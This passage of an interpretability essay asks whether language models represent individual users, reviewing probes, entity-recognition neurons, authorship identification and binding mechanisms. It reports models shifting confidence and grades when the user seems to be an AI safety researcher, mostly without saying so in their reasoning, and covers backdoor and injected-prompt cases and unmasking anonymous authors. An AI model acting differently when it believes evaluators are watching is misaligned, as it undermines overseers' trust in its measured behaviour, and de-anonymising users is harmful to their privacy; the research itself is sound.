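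The models exaggerated how much groups differ. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Such a model gives very different answers for different people even though it has no information about them except their group. Researchers comparing variance between people therefore have to use people with the same profile, or they will mistake stereotypes for information about individuals.

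### What the activations hold

Studies of networks' internal states have mostly measured group attributes. Even a name, which could help single someone out, may contribute little more than a group. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran their probes on messages that mentioned only a name, and in the Magistral model the probes identified gender from first names with a score of 0.989 and race from surnames with a score of 0.984. The probes would classify "Ana" as a woman, but they could not show whether the network also represented which Ana it was. The messages came from templates, so there were no real individuals to tell apart.

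Probes also do worse on real conversations than on templates. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user. These probes scored about 0.99 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where 1 is perfect.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, had similar difficulty with conversations from people who had reported their own demographics. Their probes beat simple baselines only slightly, and only in some of the later layers. When they asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to state each user's demographics, its answers for only two of seven attributes were better than always guessing the most common group.

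Longer chat histories probably help. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B could often infer a user's country and gender from chat logs stripped of personal details. But the model relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical topics as a sign that the user was male, and misclassified half of the women as men.

If a network can barely tell a user's group from one conversation, something else must explain why different users get different advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the same questions to the end of thousands of conversations, including questions about what salary to ask for. They then compared pairs of users by group and by topic. The average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users were:

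| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A different topic adds $173 to $194, while a different group adds only $4 to $25. In another analysis, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job searches. If Ana and Bea have the same profile but only Ana asks about jobs abroad before asking about pay, the assistant may suggest a lower salary to Ana. In a careless test, this difference would count as specific to Ana, although anyone who had asked about jobs might get the same low figure.

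The topic of a conversation can also be a proxy for the user's demographic group. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they receive slightly lower salary recommendations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues included topic in their statistical model, the influence of demographic features typically fell by about 15%.

The $1,483 may be the most interesting figure in the table because it shows that two users from the same group who discussed the same topic still got quite different recommendations. The difference could come from something lasting about each person, their mood that day, their wording, or variation within a broad topic such as "travel".

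### Person, topic and mood

Most of the experiments so far cannot separate these causes. As a simplification, treat a state as a sum:

state = group + person + topic + mood + noise

If Ana and Bea each have one conversation, a difference between their states could come from any of the last four terms. Recruiting a thousand more people with one conversation each doesn't help, because each person also brings a new topic and mood.

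Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, all in different forums. With the help of GPT-4o, they rated each post on 26 psychological dimensions, such as extraversion and attitude to risk. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between people:

ICC = Var(person) / (Var(person) + Var(occasion) + Var(error))

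Between 26% and 28% of the variation was between people, and the rest was between posts by the same person.

Harry and colleagues attribute the larger part mainly to people's changing psychological states. Some of it is measurement error, perhaps a lot, since their two methods of rating a post barely agreed on individual dimensions (an average correlation of 0.06). The quarter of the variation that lies between people includes differences between demographic groups, so it overstates how much is specific to the individual. The ratings also describe posts rather than a network's activations. Even so, one conversation may reveal more about Ana's state that afternoon than about what she is like in general.

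Averaging several conversations reduces the influence of any one mood or topic. If the person's share of the variance in a single conversation is *ρ*, their share in the average of *k* conversations is

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

If the share is 0.26 for one conversation, averaging over three raises it to 0.51 and averaging over ten raises it to 0.78. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of averaging to older, smaller models, using 10,090 short essays in which 120 service workers described how they felt. Predictions from GPT-2's states for a single essay correlated at 0.60 with how pleasant the writer's mood was at the time. Predictions from states averaged over all of a person's essays correlated at 0.75 with that person's average mood. Averaged states can therefore carry information about what someone is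 usually like, though the study did not compare people with the same demographics.

### A test that could separate them

A better experiment would have the same people talk about several topics, and compare each of them with strangers who share their profile. Ana, Bea and the people in many other matched pairs would each have ten conversations on ten different days. Everyone would discuss the same list of topics, so that Ana's habit of asking about jobs could not identify her. Each conversation would end with the same neutral question, and the researchers would record the activations at its last token. Since the question would be identical for everyone, any differences in the activations would have to come from earlier in the conversation.

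In the identification test, the researchers compare Ana's state after a conversation about holidays with two states from conversations about cooking, one Ana's and one Bea's, and try to tell which of the two is Ana's. They should develop the method on other pairs of people so that it cannot memorise these two women. Shuffling the names within each pair shows how often the method would succeed by chance.

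For the prediction test, everyone also fills in a questionnaire that the network never sees. The researchers predict Ana's answers from her state, then from Bea's, and calculate

gain = error with Bea's state − error with Ana's state

If the average gain across all pairs is positive, the states contain information about the person that the profile does not. If the gain disappears when the researchers change the topic, the states mainly contained information about the topic.

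Writing style alone could produce a positive result in the identification test. For example, Ana may never use capitals, whatever the topic. This is information about her, so it meets the criterion, but a state that held nothing else would be a very limited model of her. The researchers could rewrite every message in the same neutral style and repeat the test to see how much of the result remains.

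Poor matching is a more serious problem. If Ana is religious and Bea is not, a difference between groups could look like a difference between individuals. Adding religion to the profile and finding new pairs would show whether the gain shrinks. (For a famous person, the matched stranger would also have to be about equally famous.)

Researchers may not need to recruit anyone for a first attempt. Neplenbroek and colleagues used two datasets, one with about five conversations for each of 1,500 people and one with about 22 for each of 1,220. In the second, three-quarters of the conversations began with one of 560 prompts that the participants did not write, so many people discussed the same topics without choosing them. The comparison of topics and groups would also need to include whether two conversations came from the same person. Suppose the state from Ana's conversation about cafés is more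 similar to the state from her conversation about budgets than to the state from Bea's conversation about budgets. If the same holds for most matched pairs, the states contain information specific to the person.

### How the descriptive and causal views read a positive result

Suppose the identification test succeeds 80% of the time. On the causal view, this shows that information from Ana reached the state and that some of it did not depend on the topic. The result is also evidence that the assistant has a richer model of her, but the causal view does not require this result for the state to count as a model of her.

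The descriptive view requires much more information. Success at that rate guarantees only 0.28 bits, while it takes 7.6 to single Ana out from 200 nurses in Leeds and about 33 from everyone alive. The content must also be true of her. If her hurried typing always led the assistant to infer, wrongly, that she left school at sixteen, the error would help to identify her states but make the description less accurate. The prediction test is more informative for a defender of the descriptive view because it compares the state with facts about Ana.

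The two views also give different results when the method makes a mistake. Suppose it attributes to Ana a conversation that came from Cleo, a third nurse who has never met Ana but has the same plans and wants the same blunt advice. On the causal view, the state is a model of Cleo. On the descriptive view, a state that fits both women is a model of neither, so whether the assistant has a model of Ana would depend on whether someone like Cleo exists, even though the network and Ana's conversations would be the same either way.

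## People the model knows from training and users it meets for the first time

An assistant that confuses Cleo with Ana can draw only on their messages, because neither woman appears in its training text. If Halle Berry gives her name, the assistant can also use facts stored in its weights that she never mentioned. Those facts are available from her first message, whereas information about Ana accumulates as she writes.

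### How a name brings back facts

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) illustrates the usual account of factual recall with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Early attention layers combine information from the tokens of the name in the activation at its last token. Perceptrons in the early layers then add facts about Merkel to that activation. Finally, attention at the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, retrieves the fact that fits "mother tongue".

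*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the middle step with an idealised "Michael Jordan" feature. Whenever the feature is active, its outgoing weights add the associated facts. The model has no such weights linking Ana's name to her plans. Attention can fetch "applying for jobs abroad" from her earlier message only if that message is still in the context.

Hochman and colleagues used patching on two models, with 2,000 prompts each, to find which layers had to process a name for the model to answer correctly. On average, the name needed no further processing after layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The necessary layers were often not adjacent, and in about four cases out of five a different set of layers was also enough, so we shouldn't think of a fact like Merkel's mother tongue as stored in one place.

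They also looked for a state from which the network could spell out the full name, and found one in only 13% of cases for Llama and 9% for Qwen. The causal view requires the system to group its information as being about one person. These results suggest that the grouping may not take the form of a separate state for the person's identity, though the decoding method may also have missed some of these states.

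Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found something closer to a separate state for each entity. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other things, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. When the researchers reversed and amplified the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The neurons for 131 of the 200 entities, including 26 of the 48 people, passed a similar test.

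Activating a neuron could also bring facts back. The researchers took questions that the model could answer and replaced the name with "X". When they activated the right neuron at the "X", a correct answer appeared among the model's five likeliest next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% for another entity's neuron. (They chose the best strength of activation for each entity, which probably flatters the result.)

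Such a neuron resembles the person identity node in Burton, Bruce and Johnston's model of face recognition, which contains no facts but gives access to them. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. However, the top neuron for Helen of Troy was also the top neuron for the city of Troy. The method reads activations at the last token of a name, so it may sometimes find a neuron for a word rather than a person. The effects were also weaker or less consistent in other model families. The two studies are compatible if a single neuron can give access to facts spread over many layers.

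### Telling known names from unknown ones

A network also needs a way to avoid inventing facts about people it has no information on. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues investigated this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They gave Gemma 2 models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

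One direction was active almost only for known names, such as "LeBron James", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the made-up player "Wilson Brown". Adding the unknown direction made the smaller chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The unknown direction seems to work by interrupting the last step of recall, since it reduced attention to the name in the components that retrieve facts.

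Neither direction is a model of anyone. The known direction was active for both LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine", so it is a minimal group profile, indicating only that the weights hold facts about whatever the name refers to.

Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. Probes could separate real from invented names in every model family. In the seven models with extensive Polish training, the probe's score also rose with popularity, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other five, the correlation was at most 0.11. One of the seven was made by further training an existing model on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. How familiar someone is to a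 network therefore depends on its training text as well as the person's fame.

A model can register a name as familiar and still get facts about the person wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Polish models of different sizes on athletes. Even in the smallest model, activations separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, but under strict marking that model answered correctly about none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest answered correctly about 19. The smallest model is like Kripke's man in the street, who can barely describe Feynman. It may still have a model of each athlete on the causal view, but on the functional view it has very little information to use.

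### What a recognised name changes

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the research organisation Transluce on whether a model treats users differently when it recognises them. They tested Claude Code, which receives the user's email address, with 280 user identities in four groups of 70. One group contained well-known people in AI, such as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Another contained celebrities from other fields, such as Usain Bolt, and a third contained invented members of the American public.

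The remaining 70 were "affiliation twins". Each twin had an invented name from the general-public group but the employer and email domain of one of the famous AI people. Comparing the twins with the famous people shows the effect of a recognised name when the employer is the same, and comparing them with the general-public group shows the effect of the employer when the name is the same.

In a preliminary test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted for information about the user. When given the user's name and background, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of famous users, which confirmed that it could connect many of them with information in its weights.

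The researchers then gave Claude four tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. Claude chose what to do in dilemmas and rated its confidence that it would act that way, estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded replies out of 10, and answered borderline requests. The researchers used the same items for every identity, about 100 per task, so they could compare each person's average with the general public's.

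For famous AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its choices, estimated its chance of solving a problem 1.5 points lower, and gave grades 0.11 points lower. The twins produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer accounted for part of the effect and the recognised name added to it. On borderline requests, the average refusal rate hardly changed, but how much Claude helped and how suspicious it was varied considerably from person to person.

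The effects for some people were much larger than these averages. Claude's confidence in its choices fell by 5.0 points when Askell was the user. AI safety researchers were only 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects and eight of the ten largest.

Some differences between people will arise by chance, because Claude usually answered each item only once per person. Zhong and colleagues estimated this noise and subtracted it:

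spread between people = √(observed variance − noise variance)

They reported the results as standard deviations:

| Measure | Noise in one person's average | Spread, general public | Spread, famous AI people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its choice (points) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.54 |
| Estimated chance of solving a problem (points) | 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Grade out of 10 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.083 |

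A person's effect on Claude's confidence therefore varied about 3.5 times as much among famous AI people as among ordinary users. For the general public, the standard deviation from noise and real differences combined is about 0.63 points, so a shift of 5.0 points is nearly eight standard deviations.

An automated judge found that Claude's reasoning referred to the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), although the judge could see only summaries of the reasoning. The effect persisted when the researchers turned reasoning off. Askell's shift stayed at about 5 points, and the average shift for famous AI people fell by about a fifth.

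The researchers also invented users who worked at leading AI companies and whose job descriptions included testing models for misaligned behaviour. These descriptions lowered Claude's confidence by 3.8 points with reasoning on and 1.7 points with it off. For some of these users, Claude's reasoning mentioned their identity in up to a quarter of responses. Recognising a name and reading a job description therefore seem to affect Claude in at least partly different ways.

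### How far the result reaches

Claude was not unusual in this respect. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered confidence in 22 of them. Older models often mentioned who the user was. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. (Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models.)

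Zhong and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, using a simpler set-up. The average shifts in confidence and grades went in the same direction, but different identities caused the largest shifts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranked first, "Angel Diaz", an invented employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked second, and Askell ranked 45th.

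GLM-5.2 could not have recognised Angel Diaz, who does not exist. Chance might explain the result, or the name and the employer might have had an effect together that neither has alone. Either way, a large shift for one name does not prove that the model recognised the person. Researchers would need several twins for each famous person to see how much shifts vary among unknown people with the same employer.

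The study shows that a model's behaviour can depend on which person the user appears to be, beyond any effect of that person's employer. It did not examine activations, so it does not show where the responsible state forms. The state might form at the email address, at the name in the memory file or only when the model begins its answer.

The study also doesn't show how much information the state contains. Most of the effect was a general rise or fall across items. In the dilemma task, famous AI people and the general public reliably ranked only 13 of the 100 items differently. A single quantity, such as how closely the user studies AI systems, could have produced much of the effect.

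Recognising Askell might give the model only a better group profile. Her name could activate "prominent alignment researcher", a description that also fits some of her colleagues. A stricter test would take two equally well-known alignment researchers at the same company and patch the activations at the first person's name into the second person's conversation. If the model's behaviour changed to match the first person, the state would carry information that distinguishes the two.

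### Recognising someone from their writing

A model may recognize a user who gives no name. Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of an unpublished 125-word passage of hers. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different writer. To check that Claude was not using her account details, she had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and he got the same result.

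Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on a larger scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. The models received one text and had to name its author without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

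These reviews came from 3,342 people. Singling out one reviewer would take 11.7 bits if each had written the same number of reviews, and success at this rate requires at least 5.5 of those bits. Some of these may reflect a reviewer's speciality, which other people share. Desai and colleagues also found that an AI paraphrase only partly hid a text's author, because clues in the content remained.

The model's ability to identify a writer depends heavily on how well it knows them. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of fiction writers and asked how well it knew each one. It later identified who wrote 92% of the stories by writers it had said it knew well, but none of the 91 stories by writers unknown to it. The network may pick up Ana's writing habits just as well as Piper's, but its weights hold no name to connect with Ana's habits.

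These tests ask the model outright who wrote a text, so they don't show that it works this out when a user only wants help. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, found that Claude reliably identified him from his writing, although it said it knew nothing about him when he asked in a separate chat. The two results may be consistent, because the separate chat gave Claude none of his writing to identify him from.

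A model may also recognise an author without saying so. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up post about Opus 4.8, reports that this model refused the task more often than Opus 4.7 and never named the author correctly. Some commenters suspected that training had taught the model to withhold the name, and others that it had become less capable in general. Both explanations fit the refusals and wrong answers, but the first would gain support if a probe could still read the author's identity from the activations.

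### A network trained on one author

At the opposite extreme from a network that has read millions of authors is one that has read only one. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on about 643,000 tokens by a single novelist, such as Jane Austen or Mark Twain. They held back one book by each of eight novelists and measured how well every network predicted it. If *Lⱼ* is the average prediction error of the network trained on author *j*, the method attributes a book to

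the author *j* with the smallest *Lⱼ*(book)

The method identified the right author every time across ten rounds of training, each with different samples. It also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under L. Frank Baum's name, to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars now do.

Both content words and function words, such as "the" and "of", helped the networks tell authors apart. Networks trained on only content words reliably learned to distinguish six of the eight authors. Those trained on only function words distinguished five, and those trained on only parts of speech distinguished three.

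On the causal view, the Austen network plausibly counts as a record of Austen, since all its information comes from her books. It also persists, and it predicts what she wrote. But it cannot represent Austen as one person among others. It learned English from her alone, so it cannot separate what is peculiar to her from what every English writer does. Only a researcher who compares it with the other seven networks can see that it is specific to her. It also models only how Austen wrote, so it would be little help in advising her about night shifts.

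### When recognition joins two records

A large model stores information about many people and has to infer which of them, if any, is the user. When it identifies the user as one of them, it connects its representation of "this user" from the context to the information its weights store about that person's name. The assistant can then discuss a novelist's books with her even if she hasn't mentioned them.

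The model can also keep the two records apart while it is unsure whether they describe the same person. In the Transluce study, it sometimes stated facts conditionally, with phrases such as "if you happen to be the Nico Rosberg". Models differ in how often they commit to a wrong name. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 named the wrong author with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

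In the Transluce study, Claude was wrong whenever it took the user to be a famous person, because the researchers had written the prompts and attached the names. Claude's information about Askell was about her, but Claude used it to answer someone else. On the functional view, the combined record is therefore a bad model of the user, however accurate it is about Askell.

An ordinary user could run into the same problem. Suppose Ana shares her full name with a columnist who campaigns for nurses to leave Britain. The assistant might mix the columnist's opinions with what Ana has said about her plans, and advise her to resign before she has another job. By Evans's rule, the record is about its dominant source, which could be the columnist, since the weights may hold far more about the columnist than Ana has told the assistant. But the assistant is trying to advise Ana, so it seems better to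 say that the information in the weights is still about the columnist, and that the assistant has wrongly copied some of it into its record of Ana.

Researchers could test whether recognition joins two records by combining the methods of Yona and Zhong. They would need a model with public weights and a neuron that gives access to facts about one well-known researcher. They would present that researcher as the user, measure the shift in the model's confidence, then suppress the neuron and measure again. If the shift shrank to the size that a twin with the same employer produces, the original shift must have depended on access to the facts about that researcher in the weights. If it did not shrink, the email address or job description may have caused it, or the network may have reached the same facts by another route.

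## Keeping several people apart in one context

People often mention others when they ask for advice. Suppose Ana writes that she is a nurse and that her sister Carla, a teacher, is allergic to penicillin. A probe might find "nurse", "teacher" and "allergic to penicillin" in the activations, but it could find the same three attributes if Ana had the allergy. An assistant could represent all three and still wrongly attach the allergy to Ana.

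Researchers use the term "binding" for the task of keeping each attribute attached to the right person. Specificity depends on binding. An allergy adds detail that Ana's group profile lacks, but it makes the assistant's model of her worse if the allergy is really Carla's. The causal view also requires a system to group together information about one person, and binding experiments can test whether it does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how probes can use binding to get from separate concepts to whole propositions. The concept "allergic" is true or false only when it is applied to someone, as in "Ana is allergic."

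### Tags that link people to facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. They then asked which city each person lived in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they called a binding ID, to each name and each country:

activation at a name = content of the name + name tag *k*

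activation at a country = content of the country + country tag *k*

Alice and France get the first pair of tags, and Bob and Thailand get the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

Three kinds of swap tested this. The first replaced the activation at "France" with one from another text, where the first country was, say, Peru. The model then favoured Peru's capital for Alice, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. The information the model uses to say where Alice lives must therefore be stored largely at the country's own token.

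Next they changed the signals that encode each token's position, so that the activations for Alice and Bob traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not just pairing each name with the nearest country.

Finally, they swapped only the tags. They estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over 500 examples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the internal state for one country and subtracted it from the state for the other. The model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the name tags as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead had almost no effect.

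The link between Alice and France is therefore separate from what the model represents about either of them. The tag seems to contain nothing about Alice. In texts about three people, where chance is 33%, the model got 88% right with tags estimated from the same task and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. So the first person in Ana's conversation and the first in Bea's could get the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, so tags are not the only way to bind.

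### Position, name or pointer

Later researchers mostly took such tags to mark order, as in "first person" and "second person". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order explains the answers well when a text contains two or three pairs, but not when it contains twenty. They distinguished three ways in which a model could answer "What does Tim love?" after reading that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea:

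- The positional mechanism registers that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves what the fourth pair contains.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the name "Tim" and retrieves whatever goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism obtains a pointer to the word "tea" and follows it back to that word.

The network needs something like the reflexive mechanism because attention cannot reach later tokens. The activation at "Tim" cannot include "tea", which comes later, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that already carries "tea". Instead, it can copy a pointer to "Tim" into the activation at "tea" and retrieve it from there when processing the question.

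To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They took the activation at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the run on the first text, where the question was about Tim. Each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| What the patched activation carries | What it picks out in the first text | Answer |
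|---|---|---|
| "Second pair" (positional) | Joe and jam | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann and ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim and tea | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the patch might have carried the answer rather than a pointer. The researchers therefore used answers such as "cod", which did not appear in the first text. Patching at the same layer did not make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. The activation at the earlier layer must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

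The main test covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. In texts with twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle groups. In those middle groups, the lexical mechanism mattered most if the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most if the answer came first. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the patched position.

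The researchers then combined the mechanisms in one formula, which gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*·*N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *a* if *i* is the lexical group + *b* if *i* is the reflexive group

*N* is a bell curve centred on the position *p*, and it is wider for positions in the middle. The weights *w*, *a* and *b* come from the data, and *a* and *b* can vary with the group. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the formula's predicted distribution of answers had a similarity of 0.95 to the real one, where 1 is identical. A formula that put all the weight on the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all twenty groups as equally likely.

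Evidence from patched runs suggests that if Ana describes twenty colleagues one after another, the assistant is more likely to confuse the tenth with the ninth or eleventh than with the second. But in ordinary runs, mistakes may also depend on how similar the colleagues are.

### Who believes what

Ana might add that Carla thinks Ana is staying in Leeds. The assistant then has to attribute this false belief to Carla without concluding that Ana plans to stay. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of this problem. In its stories, two people each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

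They found a mechanism in the models that they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to content the model may need later, and the other, the pointer, goes where the model will need that content. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the content.

The model answers a question about beliefs using two lookbacks. At the word for each drink, it stores marks for the order in which the person, the container and the drink appeared. In the first lookback, it matches the marks for the person and container named in the question to the stored ones and retrieves the drink's mark, such as "second drink". In the second, it uses that mark to retrieve the word itself.

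One test on Llama-3-70B used two stories. The first mentioned beer and then coffee, and its correct answer was "coffee". The second had the people and containers in reverse order and different drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers patched the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was correct for neither story but was the first drink in the coffee story. At those layers, the activation apparently encoded "the first drink" rather than a specific drink. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea".

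When a story stated that one person could see what the other did, the model used a further mark in that sentence to give the observer the other person's knowledge. Patching the sentence could change the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. But these stories had only two characters, so "first" and "second" were enough to tell them apart. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes another index, which marks the setting in which a fact holds rather than the person it concerns. To represent "Carla thinks I'm staying", the assistant would have to get both the people and the setting right.

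### Reading the links directly

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used tags to read complete statements from a model's activations. Each of their texts described two people, with a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each. One set of probes found names and attributes at individual tokens in Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2. The researchers then measured how well the activations at two tokens, *s* and *t*, matched within the few directions that carry the tags:

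*d*(*s*, *t*) = *h*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *h*ₜ

Here *h* is an activation, *U* contains the tag directions and *S* weights each direction. For every attribute, the method picks the name with the highest *d*, which yields statements such as "Greg works as a nurse". The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where they came within 10% of the results from asking the model directly.

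The decoded statements reflected the text more accurately than the model's answers did in three situations designed to mislead the model: instructions hidden in the prompt, a backdoor planted in training, and gender bias. A model can therefore bind "nurse" to Greg internally and still answer as though Laura were the nurse. If an assistant attributes Carla's allergy to Ana, researchers cannot tell from the reply alone whether the binding failed or something later distorted the answer.

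*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) distinguishes what a model reports about who treated whom from what it uses to assign those roles. Steering along a direction may change the report even if that direction played no part in the assignment, so a changed answer does not show that the model uses the direction to assign roles. The study therefore also removes directions to test whether the model needs them to bind people to roles.

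### The user, her sister and the assistant

In a conversation between Ana and an assistant, "I" refers to Ana in her messages and to the assistant in its replies. If Ana quotes Carla saying "I can't stand nights", "I" refers to Carla. The model cannot work out whose dislike this is from the word alone, so it also has to keep track of who is speaking.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for separate places in a model's activations that represent different people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each suggesting a trait such as patience or ambition. While the model read about one character, a probe could also recover the previous character's trait, using largely different directions from those for the current character's trait. The researchers call these two sets of directions the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

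Patching showed that the model used the prior-entity slot to answer "Who came after Alice?" but not to name the tall character, even though the slot contained the information needed to do so. The model can therefore use some information about a person for one purpose but not for another.

When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the slots still depended on the order of the characters, and no slot belonged permanently to the user or the assistant. The model also represented their descriptions of themselves, such as "Me: I find myself drawn to jigsaw puzzles", in much the same way as descriptions of strangers, although traits the user described lasted slightly longer than those the assistant described.

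This seems to conflict with Viégas and Wattenberg's comparison of car owners, which suggested that a model distinguishes the user from other people in the text. The two results may be compatible, because the self-descriptions were part of a game about mostly hypothetical characters, and the probe looked for separate slots for traits, not for a general estimate of who was writing. A model could have such an estimate without having a separate slot for everything Ana says about herself.

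Some mistakes depend on how a sentence is built. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. In the first sentence, the model has to attach two people to the single word "food". Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at identifying who prepared what, and much larger open models often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also did well on the combined sentences, perhaps by spreading the two links over neighbouring tokens. So if Ana writes "Carla hates and I love night shifts", an older model might mix up the sisters, but a newer one would not.

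**Two people with one name** would cause a different problem. Suppose Ana's ward manager is also called Carla. The lexical mechanism would match "Carla" to both women, so the model would have to rely on position or on words such as "sister" and "manager". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used different names in each text, so their results do not show how the model would distinguish the two. Their formula suggests that the two Carlas would be hardest to separate in the middle of a long list, where position is least reliable. Researchers could test this by giving the women different allergies and comparing the model's error rate when they share a name with its error rate when they don't.

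The opposite problem arises when one person has two names. Ana may write that Carla is allergic to penicillin, then mention that the family calls her Caz, then ask what Caz can take for an infection. The model could answer correctly in two ways, which resemble Recanati's distinction between merging and linking files. The activation at "Caz" might carry the same tag as the earlier "Carla", so that a search for Caz finds the allergy directly. Or "Caz" might have its own tag, and the model might first look up who Caz is. Swapping the tags would distinguish the two, and blocking attention to the sentence about the nickname while the model answers should do so too. If the model looks up who Caz is, the answer should no longer take the allergy into account, but if the tags already match, the block should make little difference.

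### A thin file or a place in a list

A binding tag might be a minimal version of the mental files that the causal view relies on. That depends on whether the tag stays with the person or only marks a place in the text. The tag doesn't need to describe anyone, since the identity nodes in Burton, Bruce and Johnston's model of face recognition had no content either.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found something close to a file in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave the models texts with several facts about each person, such as that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. The facts formed a grid within a few directions of the activations, with one direction corresponding to the person and another to the kind of fact. Moving an activation one step along the grid shifted the model's answer towards the neighbouring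 fact. Each row of the grid brings together several facts about one person, as a file should, but the rows follow the order in which the text introduces people, so Jose's row depends on when he is introduced.

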